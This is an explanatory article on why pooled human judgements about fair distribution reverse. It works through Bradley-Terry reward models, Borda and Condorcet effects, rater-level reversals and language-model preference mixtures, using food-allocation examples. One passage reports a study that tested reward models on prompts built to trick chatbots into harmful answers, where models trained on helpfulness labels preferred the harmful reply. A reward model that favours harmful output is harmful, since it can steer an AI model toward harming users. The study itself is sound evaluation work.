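# When pooled judgements about fair distribution reverse: aggregation effects and reversals within individual raters

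## What a reversal in pooled distributive feedback is

Developers train AI systems partly on human judgements, and some of those judgements concern who should get what. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, list projects that have collected people's views on who should receive kidneys, donated food and medical resources. Developers usually combine the answers from many people. Sometimes the combined answers reverse, meaning that one way of dividing a resource ranks above a rival in one part of the data and below it in another, although neither option has changed.

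Food donation is a convenient example because people have built a real allocation algorithm this way. For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked with 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit whose volunteers drive donated food to recipient organisations, and asked donors, volunteers, recipients and staff how to trade equity against efficiency. The following example uses invented numbers. A charity serves three neighbourhoods, each with 100 households in need. Long drives use up volunteers' time, so a plan that sends more food to the far neighbourhood feeds fewer households overall.

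| Plan | Near | Middle | Far | Total fed | Worst-served area | Gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 20 | 170 | 20 | 70 |
| B | 60 | 45 | 35 | 140 | 35 | 25 |
| C | 30 | 30 | 30 | 90 | 30 | 0 |

One hundred people pick the best of the three plans on one form, and A wins with 34 votes against 33 each for B and C. On another form they compare two plans side by side, and 66 of the 100 prefer B to A. A developer who pools the answers to each form finds A narrowly ahead of B on the first and B ahead of A by nearly two to one on the second.

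The pooled result can reverse without any rater changing their mind. Suppose 34 of the raters care only about the total, so they rank A first, then B, then C. Another 33 look at the worst-served area and rank B, C, A. The remaining 33 want the smallest gap and rank C, B, A. These fixed rankings produce every count above. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* has the same pattern of votes, with unnamed alternatives instead of food.) But raters who did change their answers between the forms could also have produced these counts.

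### Distributive judgements

A distributive judgement is a judgement about which way of dividing benefits or burdens among people is better or fairer. Philosophers have argued for many principles for making such judgements, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* covers strict equality, desert, liberty and welfare, among others. The three rules in the food case are simple versions of well-known principles, which Hosseini and Khanna (2025) name in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*: utilitarian social welfare (the largest total), Rawlsian maximin (the best outcome for the worst-off) and equitability (the smallest gap between best-off and worst-off).

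"Maximin" is short for maximising the minimum, and "Rawlsian" refers to the philosopher John Rawls, whose difference principle permits inequality where it leaves the worst-off with more than strict equality would. Plan B fits that description because it feeds 35 households in its worst-served neighbourhood, while C feeds 30 in every neighbourhood. Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a society, so a rater who applies his principle to food deliveries is extending it to a different subject. A rater who looks only at the gap between neighbourhoods must still choose C, even though B feeds more households in every one. The most common complaint against strict equality is that it can require rejecting a plan that would give everyone more.

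Real people rarely have only one of these concerns. Engelmann and Strobel (2004), in *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments*, compare all three, along with selfishness, as explanations of what people choose. It also matters whether the rater is an onlooker or a recipient. Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, study recipients, who judge their own share of a treasure.

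*Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division* (2025) traces the practice of asking ordinary people about fairness back at least to Yaari and Bar-Hillel in 1984, who argued that a theory of distributive justice should be defensible against people's actual moral intuitions. Developers also have a practical reason to ask, because no formal definition of fairness settles every case and people find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write down the rule for one.

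### From comparisons to a training target

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the usual route from answers to a trained model, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters see two options at a time and choose the better one. The developer then has pooled feedback, meaning the answers of many raters in one dataset, often without a record of who gave which answer. Next comes a statistical model, usually the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each option a single score s and ties the scores to the choices:

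P(A over B) = exp(s_A) / (exp(s_A) + exp(s_B))

Here P(A over B) is the chance that a rater picks A when the alternative is B, and it depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give A an even chance, and a one-point lead gives it a chance of about 73%. The developer fits the model by searching for the scores that make the observed choices most probable. With language models, the options are whole responses, and a second network, called the reward model, produces the scores. It can also score responses that no rater saw.

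In the food case, raters prefer B to A by 66 to 34, B to C by 67 to 33, and C to A by 66 to 34. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best-fitting scores are roughly 0.48 for B, 0 for C and −0.43 for A. These scores imply that 71% of raters would prefer B to A, but only 66% did. The fit is imperfect because three scores have only two independent differences, too few to match these three percentages.

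The developer then trains the AI system to give high-scoring responses more often, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. A strength setting determines how much the scores count relative to the penalty. In the idealised version of the method, B's 0.48-point lead over C multiplies the odds of B against C by about 1.6 at strength 1 and by about 11 at strength 5. Halpern and colleagues warn that training can magnify aggregation errors that looked minor when the developer fitted the scores.

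The standard method treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreement as noise around a shared truth. In the food case there is no noise, because each rater is perfectly predictable, and the 66% reflects how many raters hold each principle. Lee and colleagues avoided losing these differences between raters by building a separate model of each participant's views and having the models vote.

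Giving each option a single score also rules out cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Under the formula, A beats B more than half the time exactly when s_A is larger than s_B. A cycle would therefore need s_A to exceed s_B, s_B to exceed s_C, and s_C to exceed s_A, which is impossible. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) makes this point about Bradley-Terry. According to *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), several alternatives to Bradley-Terry have the same limit because they also give each response a single score. More data won't remove the limit, because it comes from the form of the model.

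### Three kinds of reversal

A reversal is a change in which option comes out ahead, or a set of rankings that cannot fit into one order, while the options stay the same. It takes three forms, and a rater must meet a different requirement in each to count as consistent.

A frame reversal is a reversal between two presentations of the same pair of options. For example, the charity's form could list either the households that each plan feeds or the households that each plan leaves without food. Plan A feeds 90, 60 and 20, which is the same as leaving out 10, 40 and 80. If the pool favours A on one version of the form and B on the other, that is a frame reversal. A consistent rater gives the same answer both times. This requires only that someone who prefers A to B does not also prefer B to A, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* lists among the properties that philosophers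 usually take to be part of what "prefer" means. The hard part is deciding whether two presentations really describe the same pair, because a rater who gets new information from the second wording can change their answer without being inconsistent.

A switch by an individual rater is directly visible in a within-subject design, where the same person answers every version of the question. In a between-subject design, different people answer different versions. The human answers that Han and colleagues use came from a between-subject design with five treatments, which differed in the wording of the question and in how much participants knew about other people's shares. Such a design can show that wording changes a group's answers, but not directly how one person answers under two wordings. An older questionnaire by Herreiner and Puppe, which Hosseini and Khanna reuse, gave all ten of its allocation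 problems to every respondent. Because the problems themselves differed, the questionnaire doesn't test the effect of wording, but researchers can follow one person from question to question. If the developer drops the raters' identities when pooling the answers, within-subject data are no more informative about individuals than between-subject data.

A cycle needs at least three options, and its inconsistency appears only when someone looks at the comparisons together. A single rater's preferences are consistent if they are transitive, meaning that a rater who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. One traditional argument for this requirement is that a person with cyclic preferences would pay a little for each swap around the cycle and end up with the original item and less money. Philosophers dispute how widely this argument applies. They also have examples in which a person's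 preferences are cyclic for intelligible reasons, because a different feature of the options decides each comparison.

Claims that actual people have intransitive preferences need good evidence. *Transitivity of preferences*, a 2011 article in *Psychological Review*, requires evidence "beyond a reasonable doubt" and holds that unambiguous evidence was lacking. Its definition of transitivity covers groups as well as individuals, but a cycle in a group's preferences is much weaker evidence that any member is intransitive, because majority voting can produce a cycle even when every rater is transitive.

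The reversal in the food case is between two aggregation rules, so the case belongs to neither of these types. An aggregation rule is the procedure that turns many raters' answers into one ranking, score or choice. From the same hundred rankings, counting first choices puts A on top, while taking a majority vote on each pair puts B on top. Another rule, the Borda count, ranks options by how many pairwise comparisons they win across all raters. It gives B 133 wins, C 99 and A 68.

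Halpern and colleagues set out a proof that, with unlimited data and a free score for every option, Bradley-Terry scores put options in exactly the same order as the Borda count. A developer who fits the model is in effect holding a Borda election, perhaps without knowing it, and the result of a Borda election can depend on which options are on the list. Suppose we add two slightly worse copies of plan C, one that feeds 29 households in each area and one that feeds 28, and the raters who care about the gap break ties in favour of feeding more people. Everyone prefers C to its copies, so C gains 200 wins. It now has 299 to B's 267 and takes first place, although 67 of the 100 raters still prefer B to C.

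Such near-copies are common, because a language model asked for several responses tends to produce the same answer in slightly different words. The outcome also depends on whether developers replace the split answers on each pair with the majority's choice before they fit the scores. Many do, and this step can look like mere data cleaning. According to Halpern and colleagues, it turns the procedure into the Copeland rule, which ranks options by the number of majority contests they win. The Copeland rule still puts B first on the enlarged list.

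A single consistent rater cannot produce a reversal of this third type. With only one ranking to combine, all these rules pick the same winner, and adding options does not change the order of B and C. The corresponding requirement for one person's choices is that removing options they would not have chosen should not change what they choose. Even this requirement has reasonable exceptions, such as a polite guest who takes an apple when the bowl also holds an orange but declines it when it is the last piece of fruit.

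### Three readings of the same data

On the first reading, each rater is consistent but the raters disagree with one another, and the reversal is an aggregation artifact that arises only from combining their answers. On the second, it is an individual-level reversal, in which particular people change their own answers. They may do so because, as some psychologists hold, people construct their preferences when asked. Research on pairwise choices, including studies of kidney allocation, has found such answers unstable. On the third reading, which Flanigan and Si develop, a rater may care about how the whole allocation policy behaves, for instance whether the far neighbourhood always comes last, and questions about one delivery at a time make this steady concern look like inconsistency.

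Whoever builds the training target has to act on one of these readings, if only by default. If the reversal is an aggregation artifact, the remedy is to change the aggregation rule or keep the groups of raters separate, and no rater has to revise an answer. If raters change their own answers, neither remedy helps, because no way of counting can recover a settled view that a rater doesn't have. The developer then has to examine the questions and ask the same people again. If the third reading is correct, the usual practice of discarding inconsistent answers or smoothing them into a single score may delete the evidence of what those raters care about.

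## The view that aggregation creates the reversal

On this view every rater is consistent, and the reversal appears only when a developer combines their answers. The charity's food plans were one case, but that reversal needed two different counting rules. There is a stronger case in which a single rule, majority vote on each pair, contradicts itself. Suppose three raters compare three ways of dividing some benefit among three recipients:

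| Allocation | Shares | Total | Lowest share | Gap between highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 14, 15 | 32 | 3 | 12 |
| B | 5, 5, 20 | 30 | 5 | 15 |
| C | 4, 10, 12 | 26 | 4 | 8 |

The rater who maximises the total ranks A, B, C. The rater who favours the worst-off recipient ranks B, C, A, because their lowest shares are 5, 4 and 3 respectively. The rater who wants the smallest gap ranks C, A, B.

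In a majority vote on each pair, A beats B two to one because the total-maximiser and the gap-minimiser prefer it. B beats C two to one because the total-maximiser and the worst-off rater prefer it. C beats A two to one because the worst-off rater and the gap-minimiser prefer it. The group's preferences therefore form a circle, although each rater applied one rule without error. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785, and Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem later showed that the problem extends beyond majority voting.

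Each allocation wins three of its six comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same score. It predicts an even split on every pair, but the raters actually split two to one. A developer who looked only at the scores would conclude that the raters find the allocations about equally good, though none of them does.

The result is worse if the dataset lacks one of the pairs. If the missing pair is C and A, the scores put the allocations in the order A, B, C. If it is A and B, the order is B, C, A, and if it is B and C, the order is C, A, B. Each of these orders is one rater's own ranking, so the missing pair determines which of the three raters' rankings becomes the group's.

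Regenwetter, Robinson and Wang, in *Reply to Commentaries*, describe the same construction as a recipe. It requires options with three competing attributes and three people who each care about only one of them. A person drawn at random from the three will probably prefer A to B, another random draw will probably prefer B to C, and another will probably prefer C to A. A psychologist who followed the recipe might conclude that people have intransitive preferences, even though each of the three people has transitive preferences.

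The groups can differ in size. If a pool contains only these three rankings, the cycle appears whenever each group makes up less than half the raters, so even a split of 49, 49 and 2 produces it. Whether a cycle appears also depends on the options. In the charity example, raters held the same three principles, but there was no cycle. Plan B beat both of its rivals because the raters who wanted a small gap also preferred B to A.

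### How an added option changes the leader

Suppose the same three allocations are judged by five different raters, three who maximise the total and two who favour the worst-off recipient. The three who maximise the total prefer A to both B and C, and all five prefer B to C.

| Allocation | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | All wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 2 | – | 5 | 7 |
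| C | 2 | 0 | – | 2 |

A is the first choice of a majority and beats each rival head to head. But B has more wins overall, and Bradley-Terry scores fitted to all fifteen answers put B first, at about 1.55 against 1.24 for A and 0 for C. Those scores imply that 58% of raters prefer B to A, when only 40% do. No rater ranks C first, and its main effect is to add five wins to B's total, because every rater prefers B to C. If the developer drops C, only the comparison between A and B remains, which A wins 3 to 2, so A ranks first again.

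*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) has an example with the same win counts, in which five people rank colours. Three of them rank blue first, but red wins the Borda count by 7 to 6, and a model trained on their answers would favour red.

The link between Bradley-Terry scores and the Borda count matters most when the model's inputs do not explain why answers differ. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an answer but is not an input to the model. When a developer pools answers without names, the rater's identity is hidden context. They prove that the scores still follow the Borda count in that case, given unlimited data and pairs drawn uniformly at random.

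At the best fit, the model's predicted average win rate for each option must equal the observed one, since otherwise raising or lowering that option's score would improve the fit. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores must fall in the same order as the observed win rates, whatever mixture of raters produced those rates. The small penalty on large scores that the theorem allows doesn't change this order.

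Siththaranjan and colleagues also give conditions under which hidden context does little harm. If it adds the same kind of independent random variation to every option, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average utility. Raters who hold different principles of distribution don't meet that condition, because their disagreements depend on the allocation they are judging.

An experiment in the same paper shows how pooling two standards can affect a reward model's scores. The researchers used a public dataset in which half the labels reward helpful answers from a chatbot and the other half reward harmless ones. They trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one 52% of the time, and the model trained on harmlessness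 labels did so 4% of the time. The model trained on both did so 25% of the time, a rate that fits neither set of instructions.

This theorem supports the aggregation view less strongly than it may seem to, because it describes what the fitting procedure does with variation, not where the variation came from. Hidden context includes a rater's passing errors and moods as well as the rater's identity, so the result holds equally if one person's answers vary from day to day.

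How often an option appears in the comparisons can also affect the pooled ranking. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, also follows the Borda count. In one of their examples, two equally large groups disagree about which of two responses is better. Raising the share of a third response from 2% to 4% of the sampled alternatives reverses the order of the first two. More data would not prevent the reversal, because the result already assumes an unlimited amount.

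They found the same sensitivity in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The researchers treated the answers as options and estimated how strongly Republicans, Democrats and people who chose neither party favoured each one. When all alternatives were equally common, "not too likely" came first in the Borda ranking, although it was only the second or third preference of each group. A moderate change in how often each alternative appeared put a different answer first. The survey responses are real, but the strengths of preference come from a statistical model of the three groups, so the researchers demonstrated the effect on realistic numbers and did not observe these people reversing.

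An added option can also change what individuals choose, in which case pooling does not cause the reversal. Corrêa, Sankagiri and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models*, asked people which of several foods was most similar to a target food. The relative popularity of two foods shifted with the other foods on the list. A mixture of groups could cause such a shift even if every group ignored the other foods, so the researchers tested for distinct groups. The data looked like answers from a single homogeneous population, and the researchers concluded that the lists had influenced people's answers. Judging which foods are similar is very different from judging who should get what, but the study shows that disagreement between people does not always explain such shifts.

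### Averages against majorities

Developers sometimes ask for ratings instead of choices, and this makes another reversal possible. Three raters score two allocations out of ten:

| Allocation | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 6 | 1 | 4.33 |
| Y | 5 | 5 | 9 | 6.33 |

X wins a majority vote by two to one, but Y's average score is two points higher. Each rater's vote agrees with that rater's scores. If the developer had collected votes on one form and ratings on another, the pooled votes would favour X and the pooled ratings would favour Y, so it would look as if individual raters chose one option and rated the other higher.

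The average depends on how strongly raters feel, which votes do not record. If the third rater gave Y a 2 instead of a 9, that rater would still prefer Y and the votes would not change, but Y's mean would fall to 4 and X would win on both the vote and the average. Someone with only the votes could not tell the two cases apart. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no method working from anonymous comparisons can always recover the ranking by average utility, even with unlimited data. Shirali and colleagues extend the proof to raters who choose with some randomness. A single rater's inconsistent choices could in principle reveal how close two options are for that rater, but in an anonymous pool they look the same as disagreement between raters.

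Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of an imagined chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, but a minority needs the information badly. Training on comparisons teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less, even though mentioning them would benefit users more on average.

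Averaging is also problematic because it treats a 9 from one rater as equal to a 9 from another, so a rater who habitually uses the ends of the scale has more influence than one who stays near the middle. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that deferring to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Shirali and colleagues nonetheless defend the average as the natural target when one model has to serve everyone. To choose between the two, the charity would have to decide whether a household that cares intensely about a delivery should count for more, and it can't decide that from the ratings.

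### Patterns that fit nobody

Psychologists ran into these problems long before chatbots existed, because they often test theories about individuals on pooled choices. Chen, Regenwetter and Davis-Stober (2021), in *Collective Choice May Tell Nothing About Anyone's Individual Preferences*, warn that a group's combined preferences may not resemble those of any member. Even if everyone in a population satisfies one theory of choice, their pooled choices can appear to satisfy a competing theory. They add that large samples, good data and replication can neither detect nor repair the artifact, because it exists in the population itself.

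Regenwetter and Robinson (2017), in *The construct-behavior gap in behavioral decision research*, examine how researchers infer preferences from observed choices. Researchers often count how many choices, across all participants and problems, agree with a theory's predictions, or check whether the majority's choice in each problem fits the predicted pattern. Regenwetter and Robinson trace the faults in such methods mainly to two fallacies. The fallacy of composition is to draw a conclusion about the whole from its parts, for example by combining the majority's answers to separate questions and treating the result as one person's preferences. Sweeping generalisation is to apply a statement about the group to its individual members.

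Both steps fail for the three raters with whom this view began. The theory that people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A matches the majority on every pair. It also agrees with six of the nine individual choices, while the best transitive ranking agrees with only five. Both methods therefore select this theory, although no rater holds all three preferences.

Regenwetter and Robinson's example is the description-experience gap. People choose differently between gambles when they read the odds than when they learn them by sampling outcomes. Hertwig and Pleskac (2018), in *The Construct–Behavior Gap and the Description–Experience Gap*, cite an analysis of more than 40,000 trials that found a difference of about 20 percentage points for choices between a risky option and a safe one. The early explanation was that people give rare outcomes too much weight when they read about them and too little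 when they experience them. Some of the evidence for this came from pooled choices, so the pattern might have been an artifact of the pooling.

Regenwetter and Robinson modelled the differences between people explicitly. One of the original studies used six problems in each of two conditions, which gives twelve choices and 4,096 possible patterns of preference. The researchers worked out which patterns each hypothesis allows, and reanalysed three studies this way. When they modelled the two conditions together, the data favoured the early explanation over a model with no constraints, by a factor of roughly 300 in one study, more than 100 in another and more than 10 in the third. The original conclusion that preferences reverse was therefore right, although pooling had been a poor argument for it.

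Hertwig and Pleskac accept that pooling can mislead but dispute the remedy. They argue that the weighting of probabilities is only one of several causes of the gap. They also point out that people who learn by sampling see different outcomes. Someone who happens to see a rare prize less often than its true odds suggest may seem to underweight it, even though they are responding sensibly to what they saw. Hertwig and Pleskac also defend simplification, and even false generalisation, as tools that science needs.

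In *The construct-behavior gap revisited* (2019), Regenwetter and Robinson reply that the comment hardly mentions their main point. That point is that some predictions do not follow from the theories they are supposed to test, and that replicating such a test only repeats the mistake. They seem to be right, since a useful simplification can't make an invalid inference valid. But Hertwig and Pleskac's point about sampling matters for fairness surveys as well. Two raters who read the same form may picture different recipients, and a model of their preferences alone won't capture that difference.

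A pattern in pooled choices may be absent from some or even all of the individuals. Regenwetter, Robinson and Wang, in *Are you an exception to your favorite decision theory?*, calculated how many people could show the twelve effects that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used in 1979 to motivate prospect theory, their account of choice under risk. In one pair of problems, 82% of people made the majority choice in the first and 83% in the second. Together, the two answers are supposed to violate standard theory. From those figures alone, the share of people whose answers violate the theory could be anything from 65% to 99%. At most 77% of people could show all twelve effects, and possibly nobody does. These limits treat the published percentages as exact.

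Pooling can hide an effect in individuals as well as create one. The Psychonomic Society's *Betrayed by averaging* describes an experiment in which Liew and colleagues asked people to pick the guilty party from three suspects, based on two witnesses' testimony. They were looking for a compromise effect, a tendency to choose the middle option. On average people chose each suspect about equally often, so there seemed to be no effect. When the researchers sorted participants by their choices, they found six groups, none of which resembled the average. One group showed a strong compromise effect, while the others leaned towards one extreme or the other.

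Disagreement between people also appears to explain odd patterns in real pooled data. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, reports an experiment on snacks in which 84% of choices favoured KitKat over M&M's, 58% favoured M&M's over fruit snacks, and only 61% favoured KitKat over fruit snacks. There is no reversal here, but given the first two figures, the Bradley-Terry model predicts about 88% for the third. KitKats and fruit snacks may be unusually hard to compare, but Si shows that a mixture of people with consistent rankings would give the same percentages: 58% rank KitKat, M&M's, fruit snacks; 23% rank fruit snacks, KitKat, M&M's; 16% rank fruit snacks, M&M's, KitKat; and 3% rank KitKat, fruit snacks, M&M's. This mixture could have produced the data, though Si did not observe the four groups. In this dataset and another on the similarity of images, a formal test on the pooled shares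 found that differences between people explained the anomalies better than difficult comparisons did.

### How often majority cycles occur

A sceptic can accept all of this and reply that majority cycles hardly ever happen in practice. Even if three raters each pick one of the six possible rankings of three options at random, they produce a cycle in only 12 of the 216 equally likely cases, or 5.6%. The rate rises to about 8.8% with a very large number of raters. Real people's preferences are not random, and any broad agreement among them lowers the rate.

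The evidence from actual votes mostly supports the sceptic. *The unexpected empirical consensus among consensus methods* (Regenwetter et al., 2007) compared the results of four American Psychological Association elections, each with five candidates, under Condorcet's pairwise majorities, the Borda count and plurality voting. It found a consensus among the methods that theory had not led the researchers to expect. This counts against cycles and also against conflicts between the majority and the Borda count, which the five-rater example above depends on.

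*Transitivity in health utility measurement* reports complete pairwise choices by 98 people in each of two series, from which the group's majorities can be calculated. In the first series, C beats A by 61 to 37, C beats B by 58 to 40 and A beats B by 58 to 40, so the order is C, A, B. In the second, the order is B, C, A. Neither series contains a majority cycle. Few individuals had cyclic preferences either, with 6.1% in one series and 8.1% in the other.

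Data this complete are unusual. Regenwetter, Grofman and Marley (2002) observe in *On the model dependence of majority preference relations* that virtually no election or survey records a full ranking or every pairwise comparison for each voter. Researchers have to reconstruct the majorities from partial ballots, and the result can depend on the model they use. This makes precise estimates of how rare cycles are less reliable, but it gives no reason to think cycles are common.

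A better answer to the sceptic is that preference datasets differ greatly from elections. An election has a short list of candidates, while a language model can produce any number of responses. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, cite a result that with only three raters, the probability of a cycle somewhere among the options approaches certainty as the number of options grows. Cycles are also more likely when options trade several criteria against one another. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats measures such as accuracy, running time and length of output as voters on which language model is best, and finds at least one cycle in 51 of 57 test subjects. That rate is less striking than it sounds, because the search covered every set of three among six measures and every trio of models, and one cycle was enough for a subject to count. The voters were also measures rather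 than people, though three raters who each apply one principle of distribution behave much like three measures.

The way developers collect comparisons can also put cycles into the data when the population has none. Xiao and colleagues describe a common arrangement in which only one rater judges each pair. In the earlier example of three total-maximisers and two worst-off raters, a majority prefers A to both B and C. If the developer sends each of the three pairs to a rater chosen independently at random, B always beats C, A has a 60% chance of beating B, and C has a 40% chance of beating A. The dataset therefore has a 24% chance of containing a cycle. B comes out on top in 40% of cases, and A, the true majority winner, in only 36%.

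Xiao and colleagues prove that, with one answer per pair, Bradley-Terry always ranks first any option that wins all its comparisons. They offer this as a reason why training works well in practice despite the theoretical objections. But in this example, the option that wins every comparison in the data is more often B than A, so the guarantee applies to the winner among the collected answers, which need not be the winner among the raters. The rarity of cycles in large elections is therefore weak evidence about how often they appear in pooled feedback with few answers per pair.

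### Several orderings in one language model

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) applied the same explanation to language models' own choices in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They repeatedly asked seven models to choose between pairs from lists of 50 items. Two tasks were factual, comparing the populations of cities and the half-lives of isotopes. In the others, the models picked the funnier joke or decided whom a runaway car should hit, using dilemmas from the Moral Machine experiment. In one case, GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

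The researchers first asked whether random noise around a single ranking could produce such patterns. Under a large family of noise models, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should beat C at least as often as either of those happens. The models' choices broke this rule too often and by too much for noise to explain. The result held when the researchers fixed the wording of the prompt and the order of the options.

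Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five transitive Bradley-Terry rankings, in which each answer comes from one ranking drawn with a certain probability. In most cases the mixture predicted held-out comparisons as well as or better than a single ranking, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and the half-lives. So a cycle in one model's pooled answers can arise in the same way as Condorcet's, with rankings in place of voters.

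They also ran the analysis on human answers to the moral dilemmas. The largest component, with 59% of the weight, spares children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, sacrifices them to spare doctors, executives and other people of high status. The remaining 15% follows neither pattern. A single ranking of the human data would hide this split. These percentages are shares of comparisons, so they do not establish that 26% of people consistently favour the high-status characters.

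The evidence for the mixtures has gaps. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they have not validated the rankings independently and that correlated noise could imitate several rankings. In nine of the 28 combinations of model and task, the mixture settled on a single ranking, yet the models' choices still broke the rule, so those violations must have another cause. Separate rankings can also reflect confusion about a fact rather than different values. On the city task, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in two of its rankings and forty-first in the main one, when the correct position is nineteenth.

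Even where the mixture fits well, the model is still an inconsistent rater. Each hidden ranking is transitive, but the model gives conflicting answers because it draws on different rankings at different times. A person who maximises the total on some questions and protects the worst-off recipient on others can produce reversals in the same way.

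## The view that the reversal lies in individual raters

A rater may care about the total, the worst-off recipient and the gap between recipients without having decided how much each should count. When these concerns conflict, the rater has to work out an answer on the spot. People who trace reversals to individual raters think this happens often, and that the answer depends on which concern the question brings to mind. On this view, the same person can sincerely favour opposite distributions on two forms.

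Psychologists call judgements of this kind constructed preferences. *The Construction of Preference*, a review of research on preference reversals, contrasts them with existing preferences that a question merely reveals. McCaffery and Baron (2003), in *Framing and Taxation*, apply a similar idea to judgements about who should pay tax. They suggest that people find several principles attractive, such as helping children, avoiding penalties and expecting the rich to pay more. These principles can conflict, and people tend to follow whichever one the presentation makes most obvious. In the food case, the same rater might choose A on a form that prints each plan's total in bold and B on a form that highlights the worst-served neighbourhood.

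If this is right, some people should give opposite answers when a researcher asks them both questions. The aggregation view doesn't predict that.

### Divisions judged alone and side by side

In *Reversals of Preference in Allocation Decisions*, Bazerman, Loewenstein and White (1992) studied two neighbours' dispute over a vacant lot between their houses. The neighbours had to split either the money from selling the lot or a tax bill on it. Participants imagined themselves as one of the neighbours and judged possible settlements. One settlement gave the participant $600 and the neighbour $800, and another gave each $500.

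When people compared these two settlements side by side, 75% found the unequal one more acceptable, but when they rated the settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal one higher. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999), a review co-written by two of the original researchers, reports these percentages. Bazerman and his co-authors concluded that people care a great deal about how their payoff compares with the other person's when they judge a single outcome, and care more about their own payoff when they choose between outcomes.

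The equal settlement is worse for both neighbours. Someone who insists on it gives up $100 to stop the neighbour from getting an extra $300. The settlement resembles the charity's plan C, which is worse than plan B for every neighbourhood.

Hsee and colleagues do not say whether the same people did both tasks, and neither does Hsee (1996) in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, which also describes the experiment. The 1996 paper's wording is ambiguous. It defines separate evaluation as judgement by different groups of people, but it also calls the rates of reversal in this experiment "quite high", which sounds like a count of individuals who switched. Each person in the rating task must have rated both settlements, since the 71% figure is the share who rated one above the other. If those people also made the side-by-side comparison, at least 46% of them must have switched.

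The 71% is a share of people, so a few extreme scores could not have produced this reversal, although they can make average ratings conflict with votes.

Hsee's explanation, the evaluability hypothesis, is that some features of an option are easy to judge alone and others are hard to judge without a comparison. Participants can see from a single settlement whether the two shares are equal, but they can't easily tell whether $600 is a good result because they don't know what else the dispute might have produced. Equality therefore dominates when people rate one settlement at a time. When they see both, they notice that $600 is more than $500, and their own payoff counts for more.

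People understand the amount but have difficulty evaluating it. Hsee and colleagues compare them to a traveller who knows exactly what $50 is worth but can't tell whether it is a good price for a hotel room in an unfamiliar country.

In an experiment on how knowing the range of scores affects ratings, 294 students rated a university applicant who had taken an unfamiliar exam. Some students knew only that higher scores were better. On a scale from 0 to 10, those who saw a score of 1,100 gave an average rating of 5.1, and those who saw 1,400 gave 5.8. Other students learned that scores ran from 1,100 to 1,400, and their average ratings for the same two scores were 3.0 and 8.3.

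An experiment with CD players tested whether this could create and remove a reversal. One player held 5 discs and had a distortion rating of 0.003%, and the other held 20 discs and had a rating of 0.01%. Lower distortion means better sound, but few people know whether 0.01% is good. Students who saw only one player offered more for the larger one ($256 against $212), while those who saw both offered more for the one with better sound ($228 against $204). When the researchers told other students that most players had ratings between 0.002% and 0.012%, the reversal disappeared, and students offered more for the better sound whether they saw one player or both.

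This is good evidence that the explanation holds for consumer goods. For the neighbours' dispute, Hsee and colleagues offered the explanation after the result was known, and they present it as what they believe happened. A direct test would be to tell people the range of possible settlements before they rate each one. If evaluability explains the reversal, the equal settlement should then lose some of its advantage.

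People may also have learned something relevant from seeing the settlements together in the second task. A person who sees only the $600 and $800 settlement might assume that $700 each was possible, and object to the inequality for that reason. When the alternative is $500 each, they can see that avoiding the inequality would make both neighbours poorer. A rater who changes their answer on learning this may still hold the same view about how much equality is worth.

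The dispute also concerned the participants' own money, whereas raters who judge other people's shares have no payoff to consider. The explanation could still apply to them. If the charity asked people to rate each food plan separately, they would see at once that C treats the neighbourhoods equally, but they might not know whether feeding 170 households is a good total. The effect might be weaker than in the neighbours' dispute, because knowing that each neighbourhood has 100 households in need gives raters some sense of scale.

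### Schelling's child-tax puzzle

A classroom demonstration by the economist Thomas Schelling puts two principles in more direct conflict. The tax figures below come from McCaffery and Baron's later experiment on the same puzzle.

| Couple's income | Tax without children | Tax with children | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | $4,000 | $3,000 | $1,000 |
| $100,000 | $33,000 | $30,000 | $3,000 |

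Suppose tax law treats a childless couple as the normal case and gives parents a reduction, which is $3,000 for rich parents and $1,000 for poor parents. Schelling's students objected to giving the rich the larger reduction.

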